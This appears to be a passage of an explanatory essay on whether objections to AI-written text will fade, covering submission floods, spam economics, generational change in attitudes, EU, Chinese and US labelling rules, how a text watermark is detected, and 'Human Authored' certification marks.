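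Flooding is most visible to editors. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 AI-written stories in less than a month, and reopened in March. That September, Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three new books a day, which is still far more than a human author would need. Newspapers' opinion pages have had less trouble so far. Albergotti concluded in August that AI was not yet displacing many human contributors at the three papers Semafor tested.

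The flood is hard to stop because a submission needs only a tiny chance of success. Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story and accepts one AI-written submission in 10,000. Each submission then earns, on average,

$500 ÷ 10,000 = 5 cents.

If a submission costs one cent to produce, sending thousands is profitable. A ten-cent fee would end the profit and hardly matter to a good writer with a one-in-100 chance of acceptance, whose submission is worth $5 on average. But collecting a small fee is a nuisance, and it excludes writers who can't pay online.

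Email spam shows what may happen instead. In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. About two decades later, it still made up nearly half of all email, but Google said in 2015 that less than 0.1 per cent of messages in a typical Gmail inbox were spam. Readers stopped worrying because filters hid the spam from them, while the companies that run the filters still have to fight it. AI-written text is harder to filter because much of it is harmless and some of it is what the reader wants.

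People still write condolences by hand, which suggests that loss of personal contact is the objection most likely to last. Printed greeting cards are evidence against this, because millions of people happily send and receive verses written by a stranger. But the recipient knows the sender didn't write the verse, and the sender usually adds a line by hand. AI could become equally acceptable if people who struggle for words use it openly. That acceptance would not extend to a friend who presents condolences written by a chatbot as his own, and familiarity with AI may make this worse by teaching people to suspect it.

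### Waiting for a new generation

People sometimes say the objections will die out with the people who hold them. The table extends the earlier cohort replacement calculation to ten years. It assumes that newcomers replace 2 per cent of adults each year, slightly more than the true American rate, and that nobody changes their mind. In the first row, the change is 10 × 0.02 × (30 − 60) = −6 points.

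| Assumption | Newcomers who object | Those who die who object | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young object less | 30% | 60% | −6 points |
| The young object more, as in Pew's 2026 poll | 48% | 37% | +2.2 points |
| The largest fall possible | 0% | 100% | −20 points |

No comparable poll covers AI-written text, so the second row uses Pew's figures for the shares of adults under 30 and adults aged 50 and over who expect AI to harm society. On those figures, generational replacement would slightly increase worry. The third row assumes, impossibly, that everyone who dies objects and no newcomer does. Even then, disapproval falls by only 20 points in a decade, so any faster fall would require people to change their minds.

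The weakest assumption is about the newcomers, who will turn 18 over the next ten years. They are now between 8 and 17, and pollsters have hardly surveyed them. They will have grown up with chatbots, which Smiley and Fisher's research suggests should make them more favourable. Today's young adults may also become less critical once they have secure jobs, if their criticism comes from fear for their careers. Neither change is certain, but the table would look very different if both happened.

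### Labelling laws

Formal rules may outlast any of these worries. The main European rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets separate duties for the people who publish AI text and the companies that make the software. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. National regulators enforce most of it.

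Publishers must visibly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text if it informs the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) explains that a review must at least check the facts, so correcting grammar is not enough. If an editor approves an article and AI then rewrites part of it, the exemption no longer applies.

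The Commission's examples show how little AI-written text the duty covers. A self-published AI-generated book about climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it, but an AI-generated fantasy novel does not, because it does not inform the public. The law does not cover private letters or most advertisements. A newspaper could print an unlabelled column written entirely by a chatbot if an editor had checked it properly, which is close to the *Wall Street Journal* policy that Harrison Dupré reported.

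European law therefore deals mainly with accountability. Pachal likewise argues that newsrooms need a named person whom readers can hold responsible more than they need a disclosure policy. Such a rule could easily last, because it makes sense whether or not people mind AI, but it does little for readers who want to know whether a human wrote the text.

Software companies have a broader duty to mark their models' output so that other software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Around 190 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

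Anthropic's watermark is a pattern in word choice. A chatbot often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "grey" and "overcast", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern.

A simplified version shows how the check works. Imagine that at every word the key randomly marks half of the possible choices. A human writer, who does not have the key, will use marked words about half the time. If s is the share of marked words in a text of N words, the strength of the evidence for a watermark is

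z = (s − 0.5) × 2 × √N.

If the chatbot uses marked words 60 per cent of the time, a 150-word text scores about 2.4, which roughly one in 140 human texts would reach by chance. A 1,000-word text scores 6.3, which fewer than one in a billion would reach by chance. Short texts are therefore hard to judge. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the European code settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

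Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI. Light cleaning seems fairly safe. If Claude chooses 50 of the 1,000 words, s is about 0.505 and the score is only 0.3. Translation is a problem because Claude chooses every word. If a Chilean scientist writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry a full watermark, although all the ideas and arguments are hers. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

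Like AI detectors, watermarks could prolong or shorten the disputes. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. But watermarks offer limited protection against deception, since a writer can reword the text or use a model that doesn't add them.

China's rules are broader. Since 1 September 2025, companies that offer generative AI have had to attach a visible label to much of the text it produces and a hidden one to the file. People who post AI-generated material online must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers. Users can ask a company for text without the visible label, but they are then responsible for labelling it. The Chinese public has some of the most favourable views of AI in the world, which suggests that a government can impose and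 keep labels for its own reasons, such as control over information, even when the public is not especially worried.

American law requires much less. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that California's new transparency rules took effect at the same time as Europe's but cover images, video and sound rather than text.

### Publishers' rules and "human authored" marks

Academic journals are likely to keep their disclosure rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, has asked authors since 2023 to describe how they used AI and has barred them from listing it as an author. An editor who finds an invented reference will still need someone to answer for it when AI becomes ordinary.

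Newspaper bans look less durable, because a rule that forbids all AI becomes harder to apply as word processors and email programs include it by default. Picardo advises schools to write rules about honesty, effort and who does the thinking, without naming any products. Editors who did the same would need to revise their rules less often.

Disclosure may lose its value. If 95 per cent of articles carried a notice that AI had helped, readers would learn almost nothing from it, and more from a mark on the other 5 per cent. Some writers' organisations are already preparing for that. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors who register a book and declare that a person wrote it may print the mark on the cover. The Guild allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. In Britain, the company Books By People began certifying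 publishers later that year.

Magazines can also promise not to use AI in anything they print. Current Affairs' *Why We're Banning AI* commits the magazine to remaining "handmade" and urges readers to demand the same of every publication they support.

Such marks could outlast the worry about AI, because people can prefer a human author without being afraid of AI. People who own plenty of factory-made plates still buy handmade pottery. But the Guild relies on authors' word, backed by its right to sue anyone who misuses the logo, and the more readers trust the mark, the more a dishonest author can gain from using it. Friedman says writers often ask how to prove they wrote their own work, and that there is no straightforward answer.
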